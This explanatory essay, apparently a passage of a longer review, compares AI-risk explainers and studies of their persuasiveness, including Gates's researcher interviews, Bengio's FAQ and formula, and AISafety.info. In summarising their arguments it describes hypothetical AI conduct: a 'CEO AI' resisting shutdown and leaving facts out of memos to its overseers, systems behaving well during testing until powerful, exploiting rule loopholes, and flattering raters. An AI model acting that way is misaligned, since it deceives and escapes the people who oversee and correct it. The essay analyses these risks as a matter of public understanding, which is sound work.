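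Using the published data, a commenter on Slate Star Codex calculated how many readers of each text had moved in each direction.

| Text | Less persuaded | No change | More persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait But Why | 7.2% | 29.3% | 63.5% |
| Alexander's FAQ | 4.5% | 32.1% | 63.4% |
| Cantor | 4.5% | 33.6% | 61.9% |
| Cohen | 4.3% | 31.4% | 64.3% |
| Control | 5.5% | 44.1% | 50.4% |

Taken literally, the result means that half the control group found AI risk more persuasive after reading about something else. The commenter didn't explain the calculation, but it may have counted blank first answers as zeros. About half the participants had no pre-test, so all of them would then appear to have been persuaded, and hardly anyone in the control group would really have moved up. The AI texts still scored 12 to 14 percentage points higher than the control.

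Politeness may explain some of that lead. One participant admitted feeling obliged to raise at least some scores to avoid seeming closed to argument. Alexander pointed out that half the sample had taken no pre-test, so they had no earlier scores to raise, and their results were similar. The commenter who had brought up the problem replied that, even without a pre-test, people may be more willing to endorse a claim when someone is trying to convince them of it.

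A control group can correct for politeness only if its members think they are reading a real attempt to persuade them. Some participants did, and were puzzled about how the essay related to AI risk. Another recognised the control immediately and repeated the pre-test answers from memory. The essay also wasn't entirely neutral, since one reader took from it a new argument that humans may be unable to simulate human-level intelligence, which would make the AI texts look slightly better by comparison.

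### One FAQ against three essays

The texts may have differed in persuasiveness even though the experiment found no significant difference. Alexander didn't report how small a difference he could have detected. Each text had at least 600 or so readers. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, he had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points between two texts. That is nearly as large as the whole average rise, so the FAQ could have been considerably more or less persuasive than the essays without the difference reaching significance.

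The experiment included only one FAQ, which also differed from the essays in author, tone and length, so even a clear win for it would have been hard to credit to its format. Cantor said his essay was only about 20% as long as the other texts. The FAQ may have been at a disadvantage because its arguments were familiar to these readers, only about 2% of whom had never heard of the debate. It may also have had an advantage, because people who read Alexander's blog tend to like his writing.

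Cohen's text had a question-and-answer part that Alexander left out. On Cohen's website, separate pages answered objections such as "We should just not make AI" and discussed why some experts weren't concerned. Including them would have revealed where the essay came from. After the results appeared, Cohen reported 349 visitors to his home page, 16 to the most popular page of objections, and 103 visits to all eleven such pages combined. Most visitors apparently read no objections, or at most one or two, though readers could choose the ones that interested them.

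Several commenters said they preferred the FAQ's style, and one wondered why it hadn't done better. But how much readers liked a piece was a poor predictor of how many people it persuaded. One reader thought the Wait But Why essay was even worse than the control and complained that its graphs had no units, yet it seems to have persuaded about as many people as the others.

The results after a month are less reliable, because about 35% of the original participants didn't return. When a commenter suggested that people who disliked the subject had dropped out, Alexander answered that the half-point rise had happened within a day. Dropout between the surveys therefore can't explain the original result, but it could have affected the finding that two-thirds of the effect lasted. A reader also told Alexander, in *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, that the form had no option for people with birth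 dates ending in 8, who made up half the control group. He corrected the form, but some of those people may already have given up.

Alexander dismissed the drop in Cantor's group as noise, while reporting that the group was still significantly ahead of the control. A commenter objected that Cantor's readers differed more from the other AI groups than from the control group, so it made little sense to call the smaller difference real and the larger one noise. Alexander could have argued that a difference he only noticed afterwards needed a stricter test. Still, the texts look less equal after a month than they did on the first day.

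### Later tests

None of the later tests isolates the effect of the question-and-answer format. That would require writing the same content as both a FAQ and an essay, then randomly assigning readers to one or the other. Researchers have instead compared texts by different authors, tested single arguments, or surveyed people before and after an event.

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked machine-learning researchers to rate introductory materials. They chose people at random from those who had papers at three major conferences, and 28 to 30 of them rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt came first overall, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman. Texts by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith did badly, although Gates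 and Burns thought they were great and knew they were popular with effective altruists.

In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, but nobody measured whether the materials had changed their minds. Readers of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely discuss AI risk, so he may have won partly by saying little that anyone would dispute. We also can't learn much from the ratings about answering questions, because participants watched the first 48 minutes of Gates's talk and were told to skip the Q&A.

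Four casual polls came closer to testing one feature of FAQ explainers, which is that they state objections. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (Grace, 2024) describes the polls, which had about 570 participants in total. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, and then estimated it again.

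In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change. Grace and her colleague Nathan Young then removed the counterarguments, and estimates went up overall. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and estimates rose by about 1.3% on average. A split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in fifteen.

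This suggests that a FAQ's readers may remember an objection and not the answer. But Grace described the counterarguments as simply listed under each argument, whereas a FAQ replies to them. She also compared polls taken at different times, and the poll with counterarguments was very small.

Grace also included a control argument, that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. They may just have thought it was a good argument about music. The appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. According to a commenter, it implied that experts put the risk at around 5%, while participants had started with an average of 24%.

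Many more people report a change when asked directly whether they have become more concerned. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, 79% of participants said their concern had increased after spending an average of three minutes on educational material. In Grace's main poll, 65% of people gave the same estimate before and after reading. The two studies used different materials and questions, but people who have just read a warning may also feel that "more concerned" is the expected answer.

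Field's 2025 survey of AI experts had a design more like Alexander's. Field randomly assigned each of the 111 participants one of four texts: an essay by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts was a FAQ. Participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading. With about 28 people per text, only large differences would be detectable. Field found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Alexander had seen a similar pattern among his readers, but suspected that people study AI risk because they already think it matters.

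Some of the results from other researchers' tests of short messages suggest that the choice of topic matters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children had the most potential. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children before moving on to future catastrophes. The Superintelligence FAQ instead starts by defining superintelligence. These tests concerned support for action or regulation, though, which isn't the same as understanding or accepting an argument.

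One of Alexander's participants wondered whether a conversation about a reader's own objections would be more persuasive than an article. An event at Harvard in March 2026 provides a little evidence. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments and common questions to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

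In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Alexander's half point is also about 6% of his 1-to-10 scale, although he asked different questions.

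Newcomers' estimates changed most. Among the 15 people with a little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggested that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but two people are too few to show a trend. The survey had no control group, and everyone had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Since the survey covered the event as a whole, it can't show whether the talk or the answers to questions changed people's minds.

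## Two explainers written for sceptical AI researchers (2023)

Many AI researchers have technical reasons for doubting that AI could cause a catastrophe. Two explainers from 2023 start from those doubts. One is AI Risk Discussions, a website based on interviews with researchers. The other is a FAQ by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems.

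### Interviews with 97 researchers

Vael Gates, who also co-wrote the study of introductory materials, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Interviews*, a page on the AI Risk Discussions site, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates recruited people by cold email, paid them, and interviewed them on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes.

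The email didn't mention AI safety, so it shouldn't have attracted people who were keen to argue about it. But few people replied, and Gates thought those who did were friendlier than average, so the people who took part weren't a random sample even though the list of names was random. They included 38 PhD students, and about two-thirds of the participants worked only in academia.

Gates put the argument to them in steps and asked for a reaction to each. Gates first described how neural networks had gone from recognising images to writing text and some computer code over the ten years to 2022. Gates then asked whether, if money and talent kept pouring in, people would ever build a system general enough to do every human job, including a chief executive's, and if so, when.

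The second step was the alignment problem. Gates asked participants to imagine telling a "CEO AI" to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Researchers find it hard to express wishes like these in mathematics that a system can optimise. Gates then asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

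The third step was about instrumental goals. The CEO AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If it needs their approval and they want a one-page memo, it can leave things out of the memo.

Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang labelled the answers by theme, and Maheen Shermohammed then analysed the transcripts, according to the launch post *“AI Risk Discussions” website*. The table shows how many people accepted or rejected each step at any point in the conversation.

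| Step | People with a recorded response | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will eventually build very general AI | 96 | 73 | 30 |
| Such systems will miss what their designers intended, and this is dangerous | 95 | 55 | 58 |
| Such systems will have reason to avoid being shut down, and this is dangerous | 91 | 55 | 51 |

The last two columns add up to more than the number of respondents because some people took both positions, at least 18 on the alignment argument and at least 15 on the shutdown argument. Shermohammed counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, which gives acceptance rates of 58% and 60%. A stricter rule would have given lower rates. Accepting one argument didn't guarantee accepting the other. Of the 68 people in academia who responded to both, 44% called both valid.

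Most participants thought very general AI was possible but distant. Of the 73 who expected it, 32% said it would take less than 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said longer, and 28% gave a very wide range. A few people gave more than one answer. Those who said it would never happen most often said they couldn't see it coming from current progress. Of the 30 people who at some point said "never", nine also estimated when it might arrive.

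### The commonest objections

Some participants thought researchers would solve alignment in the normal course of developing AI, although the views grouped under this heading varied. Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, so a badly aligned AI might be no worse than a badly aligned person. Some expected developers to test their systems and catch any problems before release. Some said that nobody would give a system a dangerous objective, and others said that alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

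The two most common replies to the shutdown argument were similar. Participants said that designers would choose an objective that didn't create the incentive, or that humans or other AI systems would monitor the AI. Seventeen people were more worried about humans misusing AI, and eleven thought other large risks to humanity were more dangerous.

Some of these objections probably came from how Gates asked the questions. The alignment question used the word "exactly", which makes it easy to reply that near enough will do. The CEO AI follows an objective that somebody wrote down, so the obvious answer is to write a better one. An example about a system that learns its goals from training, in ways its makers can't see, might have drawn different objections.

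The counts are rough as well. Huang did most of the labelling, nobody checked all of it, and Gates skipped some questions when a participant seemed uninterested or frustrated. The list is still good evidence that these doubts are common among researchers, but it can't show which is most common.

In July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the participants to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said it had, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. The question didn't cover which way their beliefs had moved. Among people who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Shermohammed took this to mean that even unconvinced participants found the conversation interesting, but it could also mean that some of them left with better reasons for their doubts. Of the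 13 people who had told Gates they might be interested in long-term safety research, none reported doing anything new.

### Turning the interviews into branching questions

Lukas Trötzmüller had collected objections from effective altruists, a different group whose members look for the most effective ways to help others. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) reported interviews with 22 of them. Many effective altruists consider AI a leading danger, but he chose people who doubted either the risk itself or the importance of working on it. In earlier conversations he had found that some sceptics reasoned well, while others relied on arguments already convincingly refuted in texts they had never come across.

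He used both sets of interviews to write an interactive walkthrough for the AI Risk Discussions site, with guidance and some writing from Gates. They announced it in February 2023 in *AI Safety Arguments*. They wanted to reproduce the experience of being interviewed, and thought a single article covering all the objections would be too long. The walkthrough has five chapters: when generally capable AI will arrive, the alignment problem, instrumental incentives, how AI might be dangerous, and working on safety.

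Each chapter opens with an argument, and readers say whether they agree. Those who disagree pick the objections they share from a list. Each objection leads to a short article with possible counterarguments. Most of the objections and counterarguments come from Gates's interviews. The chapter on how AI might be dangerous has no counterarguments.

A reader of the alignment chapter might disagree because they expect developers to test their systems before deploying them. The reader selects that objection, reads the article about it, and says whether they find the counterargument plausible. The walkthrough then returns them to the start of the chapter, where they can choose another objection or go on to instrumental incentives. The table of contents marks where they have agreed and disagreed, and the last page shows all their responses next to the average visitor's. They can also leave public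 comments along the way.

Testing is a good objection, because engineers make most products safe that way. Alexander's FAQ had already replied that a system with bad goals might behave well until it had the power to do otherwise. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, gives a reply that doesn't require the AI to deceive anyone in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks. But once a company has trained a model, someone could steal it even if the company halts the project, so a test just before release would come too late to prevent that risk.

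The comparison with the average visitor is not very informative because Gates and Trötzmüller first released the walkthrough to effective altruists and alignment researchers. These early visitors were probably much more worried about AI than the researchers the pair hoped to reach. One commenter found *AI Safety Arguments* more engaging than other presentations because it was interactive, and suggested telling people how many visitors had completed it.

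Trötzmüller had reservations about the rigour of some of the arguments. He and Gates also doubted whether the walkthrough was the best way to talk to people. In a conversation, people can phrase their own objections and push back against the reply, whereas in the walkthrough they choose from a few options and then, as the two put it, "get lots of text trying to counter their arguments". They worried that this might make some readers more resistant. Their worry fits the small poll in which people who saw counterarguments moved away from the claim they were reading about, although that poll didn't test an interactive format.

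### Bengio's dialogue with a sceptic

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), Bengio wrote both sides of a conversation between a questioner who believes there is no need to worry about very capable AI and a respondent who is concerned. He said he wanted to clarify the arguments first for himself, because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". The FAQ had 22 questions when he published it. He received more afterwards and added one about how software with no body could threaten anyone.

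He called an AI "superhuman" if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. It is "superdangerous" if it would also pose a significant threat if its goals led to catastrophe, for example because it is good at strategy, persuasion or hacking. The terms separate a system's abilities from its goals. Sceptics often accuse the other side of blurring this distinction.

The sceptic's first objection is that current AI is missing fundamental pieces, has no intentions, and may need decades or centuries to reach human intelligence, if it ever does. Bengio agreed that pieces were missing, because AI had become good at quick, intuitive judgement but still lacked slow, deliberate reasoning. However, he thought huge investment was going into closing that gap. He estimated with 95% confidence that superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away, and compared preparing for it to preparing for pandemics, whose timing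 is also uncertain.

On intentions, he replied that many systems already have goals. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, developers specify a reward and the system learns to obtain it. This answers sceptics who think machines can't pursue goals, but it is less helpful against those who doubt that machines would pursue goals outside the game or task they were trained on.

Bengio ended by arguing that an AI needn't surpass people at everything to be catastrophic, since even a virus could destroy humanity. The example shows that a disaster doesn't require intelligence, but a virus is dangerous because it copies itself inside human bodies. To apply the point to AI, he needed to name a narrow skill that would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Two questions later, he described an AI that is good with words but not with robots and that manipulates or pays people to act for it.

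In the second question, the sceptic returned to the missing pieces. Researchers often think they are about to reach the top of the mountain and then find another one behind it, so the sceptic asked why this time would be different. Bengio answered "Very true" and conceded that there might be a major obstacle nobody could see. He then based his case for acting on how bad the outcome would be if there wasn't one, which is a weaker claim than a forecast and harder for a sceptic to dismiss.

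In the eighth question, the sceptic argues that a superhuman AI told not to harm humanity would understand people's needs and values, so alignment isn't really a problem. Bengio gave two answers that are somewhat at odds: that understanding what people want isn't the same as doing it, and that it is hard to make sure a system understands human intentions at all. A sceptic who has watched chatbots explain moral dilemmas sensibly will find the second answer weak, and the objection already assumes that the AI understands.

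Bengio's own example supports the first answer better. Societies write laws to make companies behave, and companies find loopholes all the time. Their lawyers generally know what the law was meant to achieve, so the trouble isn't a lack of understanding. Bengio also noted that developers train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, which rewards a system for pleasing and convincing the raters, not necessarily for telling the truth.

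Bengio then conceded that he was "quite confident" people could build a safe superhuman AI if they gave up on agency and built an "oracle", which answers questions but has no goals of its own. However, somebody else could easily attach a program that queries the oracle for the next step and carries out the answers. Auto-GPT, released in 2023, had already done this with ChatGPT. So even if the technical problem has a solution, people have to be willing to stick to it, which he considered a political problem.

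In the sixteenth question, the sceptic says that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does and drowns out the marginalised people who speak about that harm. Bengio called this "a very important point" and noted that he had worked on the social effects of AI for years. He compared the issue to climate change, where nobody would use today's droughts as a reason to ignore future sea-level rise.

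The comparison shows that both problems deserve attention, but the sceptic claimed that one was crowding out the other. Bengio addressed that too. He thought the publicity about extinction had sped up political discussion of AI regulation, citing statements by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak, and so had done more to address present harms than any earlier effort. This was his impression after a few months of intense coverage, and discussion doesn't always lead to rules that protect anyone. His most practical argument was that the two groups need many of the same things, including audits, oversight and tests for potential harm.

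### The poll and its formula

Before the questions, Bengio asked readers to estimate four probabilities, and at the end he asked them to do it again. Everyone was to assume that society made no relevant change to its regulations. The four statements are:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if A is true, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
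- **C:** if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- **D:** if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

He wrote the probabilities of these statements as PA, PB, PC and PD, and combined them into an approximate risk of catastrophe:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

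The middle part is the chance that B, C or both happen. The easiest way to calculate it is to subtract the chance that neither happens from 1. The last part is the chance that the defences fail.

Suppose a reader chooses 0.5 for PA, PB and PC, and 0.8 for PD. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the chance of at least one is 0.75. The defences fail with probability 0.2. The risk is therefore 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.075, or 7.5%.

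Multiplying (1 − PB) by (1 − PC) treats B and C as independent once A is true. They probably aren't, because both become more likely if many people can use the system and nobody supervises them. With the numbers above, the risk would be 5% if B and C always happened together and 10% if they never did. The estimate for PD matters more. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the risk, and lowering it to 0.6 doubles it. A single PD also has to cover both a terrorist's AI and one that has escaped its owner's control, although defences might work much better against one than the other.

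Bengio added that cutting the number of people with access to such systems by a factor of a thousand would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. In the same case, if everyone with access is equally likely to cause trouble, independently of everyone else, the chance of B or C falls from 0.75 to about 0.0014. The overall risk then falls from 7.5% to about 0.014%, a roughly 540-fold reduction. This helps explain why many of his answers recommend restricting access to the most powerful systems.

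He also advised averaging the final product over many people's answers, which can give a very different result from averaging each probability first. For example, two experts might both choose 0.5 for PB and PC. One thinks superhuman AI is likely and the defences are poor, with a PA of 0.9 and a PD of 0.6, so her risk is 27%. The other has a PA of 0.1 and is certain the defences will work, with a PD of 1, so his risk is zero. Their average risk is 13.5%. Averaging their probabilities first would give a PA of 0.5 and a PD of 0.8, and the formula would give 7.5% again.

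The result assumes that governments do nothing, so it isn't a forecast. It mainly helps sceptics see where they disagree. A sceptic who gets a tiny number can tell whether it comes from doubting that the technology will arrive or from trusting the defences, and those reasons need different answers.

### The 2024 essay

About a year later, after chairing an international scientific report on AI safety and debating many critics, Bengio returned to the subject in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He describes each objection himself before answering it, rather than writing another dialogue with a sceptic. A long introduction leads to thirteen sections, most with headings such as "For those who think that AGI and ASI will be kind to us". (AGI here means AI at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task, and ASI means superintelligence.)

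He left out the poll, the formula and his own forecast range. He wrote that nobody knows when AGI will arrive and that laws and treaties take years to put in place, so governments should plan for both a short wait and a long one. He split the sceptic's old first question into three, for readers who think AGI is impossible or centuries away, readers who think it is decades away, and readers who expect AGI but not superintelligence.

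Some of the new sections reflect how political the debate had become. In one, Bengio responds to the fear that China will get ahead if the West slows down. He argues that an AI outside anyone's control wouldn't stop at borders, so both sides have a reason to cooperate on safety. In another, he considers whether a treaty could work when software is so easy to hide. He suggests controlling the advanced chips needed for training, since only a few companies make them, but admits that this could fail if training became far cheaper. He also gives open-source AI, which he had discussed in 2023, a longer section of its own.

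Another new section deals with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Some critics say that worrying about extinction makes the same mistake, because an enormous loss can make any probability seem important. Bengio cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, and said that 5% isn't tiny. This is a good reply if the survey is roughly right. In the next section he acknowledged that such numbers are only subjective judgements and that policy shouldn't rest on them alone.

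His answer about loopholes became more precise. Like MIRI and Alexander, he expected an AI to find ways around a safety rule, but he specified when. If the AI can easily reach its goal without breaking the rule, however the rule is read, there is no problem. If the goal and the rule are hard to satisfy together, the AI will look for a way to satisfy both, and is likely to find a reading that follows the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose. This argument avoids the weakness in his 2023 answer because it doesn't depend on the AI misunderstanding anyone.

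He also became less patient. In 2023 he often began by agreeing with the sceptic, but in 2024 he wrote that many of the arguments he had heard were intuitions without a convincing chain of reasoning, and that people should have very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. When discussing present harms, he said people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe. He regretted the "infighting" among people who all wanted to protect the public, and blamed the technology lobby for weakening legislation. This criticism may be accurate, but a sceptical researcher who doesn't work for the lobby may feel that it isn't addressed to them.

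### Who chooses the words of the doubt

Gates and Trötzmüller asked people what they thought and recorded the answers, while Bengio drew on arguments he had heard from others and then revised his draft with feedback from 22 people. Several of them, including Stuart Russell and Dan Hendrycks, were already well known for warning about catastrophic risk, but he also consulted Sasha Luccioni, who is known for studying AI's present social and environmental harms.

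The two methods produced different lists. None of Bengio's original questions directly covers whether testing before release would be enough or whether alignment needs to be perfect, although both doubts were common in the interviews. But he gave several questions to democracy, surveillance and open science. Gates's interviews focused on whether the technical argument was valid, so they were less likely to bring up objections to what governments might do about the risk.

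A fair complaint about both explainers is that the same people wrote the doubts and the answers. Bengio's sceptic asks why anyone "in their right mind" would tell a computer to destroy humanity, and Bengio can easily reply that many people in history were not in their right mind. A stronger sceptic would have asked how many such people could get hold of the system and why the police wouldn't stop them. The sceptic does raise a harder objection when he warns that fear of extinction could lead to a government camera around everyone's neck, and Bengio can only answer that people must work hard to prevent it. But Bengio always has the last word, and the sceptic seldom gets to respond to an answer.

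Trötzmüller had considered modelling a project on Skeptical Science, the website that rebuts common myths about climate change. A reader of *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* replied that this approach suits a subject on which scientists largely agree, and suggested inviting prominent sceptics and proponents to present and debate their best arguments. The walkthrough did not include such a debate. Its objections came from real sceptics, but Trötzmüller selected and worded them. Readers who suspect that he weakened an objection can compare it with the anonymised transcripts that 83 of the researchers allowed Gates to share.

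## AI Safety Info: a site built from readers' questions

Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started AI Safety Info. Visitors to the walkthrough by Gates and Trötzmüller had to choose their doubts from a list. The volunteers behind AI Safety Info also wanted to hear questions in people's own words, so they collected them from YouTube comments, forum threads and the site itself.

### From a Discord bot to a website

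AI Safety Info grew out of Stampy, a bot in the Discord chat group for Miles's viewers. According to Longterm Wiki's *Stampy / AISafety.info*, a largely machine-written page, the bot copied interesting comments from his videos into the group for discussion. Members marked good replies with a stamp emoji, and once a reply had enough stamps, Stampy could post it on YouTube as an official reply from the channel. A stamp from someone who had earned many stamps counted for more than one from a newcomer, much as Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from heavily linked pages.

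The stamps are a joke about a thought experiment that Miles has used in his videos. A machine's only goal is to collect stamps, and it is intelligent enough to turn everything within reach, including people, into more of them. The idea is the same as the paperclip maker that one of Alexander's readers tried to make safe. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the Stampy team introduced its mascot as a teacher of "stamp maximization", then corrected this to "AGI Safety".

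The Discord group also set up a wiki to store questions and answers. *Student project for engaging with AI alignment* invited students to write and organise entries there and to give feedback on the software, which was still a prototype.

The website started at stampy.ai, but people told the team that Stampy wouldn't be serious enough for serious readers. The team built a second, more professional-looking version called Alignment.Wiki and said it would probably move again, to aisafety.info. By May 2023, AISafety.info was describing itself as Stampy's "professional-looking face". AISafety.info's slides from April 2023, *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot*, still list both stampy.ai and aisafety.info. By then the team kept its edited answers in Google Docs and Coda, an online workspace.

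### Questions from the forums

The team also started threads on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong for questions that people "might otherwise worry seem dumb". People didn't have to search for an existing answer first, and could even ask something they already knew to see how others would explain it. Anything posted in the threads could end up on the site, so the team suggested writing slightly longer answers that would also cover similar questions. Visitors to the site could type in their own question and click "I'm asking something else".

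Some of the questions were ones any newcomer might ask. One person asked anonymously how programmers can build something without understanding its inner workings, and whether programmers are more like cross-breeders than car designers. steven0461, a member of the team, posted this and other anonymous questions, including one about why no alien superintelligence has killed us already.

Other questions came from people who knew the community well. In the May 2023 thread, a student on a one-year computing course asked whether to take an online class in reinforcement learning, and someone else wanted arguments for working on AI safety instead of wild animal welfare. A third person would think "ok so we're all going to die" after reading one article and that everyone was fine after reading another, and asked where the two sides begin to diverge. AI risk is a familiar subject on both forums, so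 these threads were a poor way to find out what a complete stranger would ask, and YouTube comments were probably better.

The threads also produced disagreements. In an earlier one, someone asked why researchers talk about aligning AI with human values and leave out other animals. One reply was that the hard part is getting an AI to adopt any particular values, no matter whose. The questioner doubted this, because people and animals have conflicting interests. Another reply cited a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which gives a unique way to combine everyone's preferences if everyone meets certain standards of rationality. The questioner answered that people don't meet those standards, and that groups wouldn't accept such a method, just as countries wouldn't hand unlimited power to the United Nations.

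Miles argued that the same difficulty exists within one person, whom he called "a barely coherent mess of conflicting wants and goals", and that a method that could settle those conflicts well should also work for a group. The questioner replied that many people would be happy to use AI to harm or kill others, and guessed that aligning an AI with one person would solve less than 20% of the problem. Miles's comparison is weakest in these cases, because enemies may not want to settle their conflict, as someone torn between two wishes usually does.

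### Finding a way through the answers

LessWrong's *AI Safety Public Materials* dates the site's soft launch to 5 October 2023. The site had 280 answers online at the time and hundreds more in draft. The team wanted forum readers to find the mistakes before Miles sent his much larger YouTube audience there.

The site presented its questions as a column of boxes. Clicking a box opened the answer and added related questions that the writers had chosen in advance. Readers could open those to follow a subject further, or click at the bottom to see more questions. Technical terms had a dotted underline, and a definition appeared when a reader moved the pointer over one. Each answer had an edit button that led to the Google document containing its text, where anyone could leave comments or suggest changes.

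After a few clicks, the page became cluttered. One reader complained that closing a question didn't close the ones that had opened from it. The only ways to clear the page were to delete the end of the web address and reload, or to click the Stampy logo. The reader couldn't tell which question had led to which, and some seemed unrelated to the question above them. This reader might have read everything under an interesting heading on an ordinary website, but found this design "pretty demotivating".

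steven0461 agreed that the page was confusing and said the team already planned to change how questions opened and closed. Some of the apparently random questions could have been left over from an answer the reader had opened earlier. Any that were neither leftovers nor on a list of related questions were a bug. Someone else asked for the page to scroll by itself so that the whole answer came into view.

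Another reader began with the section "New to AI Safety" and got stuck on its opening claim that AI systems had grown "increasingly capable". The reader asked what they were capable of and what kind of systems they were. The section then predicted that they might soon have superhuman skill, without explaining how. The reader thought that anyone who didn't know the basics of AI would probably give up at the following sentence, which mentioned human extinction. steven0461 replied that a site for all audiences has to balance gaps in the reasoning against length and breadth, and that this section could use a little more text and a few more links.

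The same reader found it excessive to underline a term such as AGI every time it appeared, and suggested defining only the first instance. steven0461 thought this sounded reasonable, but pointed out that people might then come across a term without realising it had been defined earlier. The problem is greater when readers choose which answers to open and in what order, because the writers can't know which instance each person will see first.

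The AISafety.info team had asked above all for reports of factual and logical errors, especially ones that weren't obvious. But the public comments under the announcement were mostly about the interface and the wording. Specialists may have corrected the answers directly in the Google documents.

### What the site covers

*What is this site about?*, one of the shortest answers on AISafety.info, says the site is primarily about existential risk from future misaligned advanced AI. It explains that the dangers have to be on the scale of human extinction, though the team grants that many smaller risks are also significant. They have to come from future systems that can outsmart people, not from today's, and from AI acting in ways its designers and users didn't intend, which leaves out people who order an AI to do harm.

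The team says it aims to inform people about the risk of extinction, not to advocate any particular policy for dealing with it. It wants the content to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general. The team says these researchers often disagree substantially, and when they do, it tries to represent all of the major positions.

The document behind this answer also has space for alternative phrasings of the question, a list of related questions and a scratchpad. In the scratchpad, someone at AISafety.info planned a separate article about who writes and funds the site. The document also includes a note that the answer resembles another one, "What is Stampy's AI Safety Info?" Such overlaps happen easily when many people add questions to the same collection.

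In a slightly different version of the answer, AISafety.info's stated aim is only to "mention" all major positions, which is easier than representing them. That version also names ChatGPT as an example of the existing systems that aren't the main subject.

These limits exclude some worries that other explainers take up. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed were more worried about people misusing AI, and Bengio's formula includes a separate probability for misuse. The person who asked about animals was also worried about misuse, and someone in that thread agreed that getting an AI to do what its user intends does "basically nothing" to prevent it. A site about unintended behaviour doesn't address this worry.

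### Two introductions in continuous prose

For a while, AISafety.info's introduction for newcomers was a brief overview. It ended by suggesting that they explore "the links below or in the sidebar", so beginners had to decide what to read next. In 2025 the team wrote two longer introductions that gave them a reading order.

The plan included an overview video for the home page, which Miles would film. In *Feedback wanted! On script for an upcoming ~12 minute Rob Miles video*, posted on 23 January 2025, melissasamworth (2025) asked forum readers to comment on the script. The team intended the video for effective altruists who worked on other causes and had said that most material on AI safety was too technical or specific. The team also wanted to give people who were already worried about AI a link to send to friends, because they had said that explaining it themselves was "difficult, tiresome,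 and easy to get wrong".

In AISafety.info's *Community Feedback Request* of 5 May 2025, the team asked for comments on the two written introductions, which a video by Miles would link to. It expected between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views. The introductions were for "a reasonably smart member of the general public" and were meant to be concise, non-combative and frank about the team's beliefs.

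The short one, *A case for AI safety*, takes about 16 minutes to read. The team wanted it to give a decent picture of the subject to someone who would read nothing else about it. Most of its headings are claims, such as "Modern AI Systems Remain Fundamentally Opaque", rather than the questions a FAQ would have.

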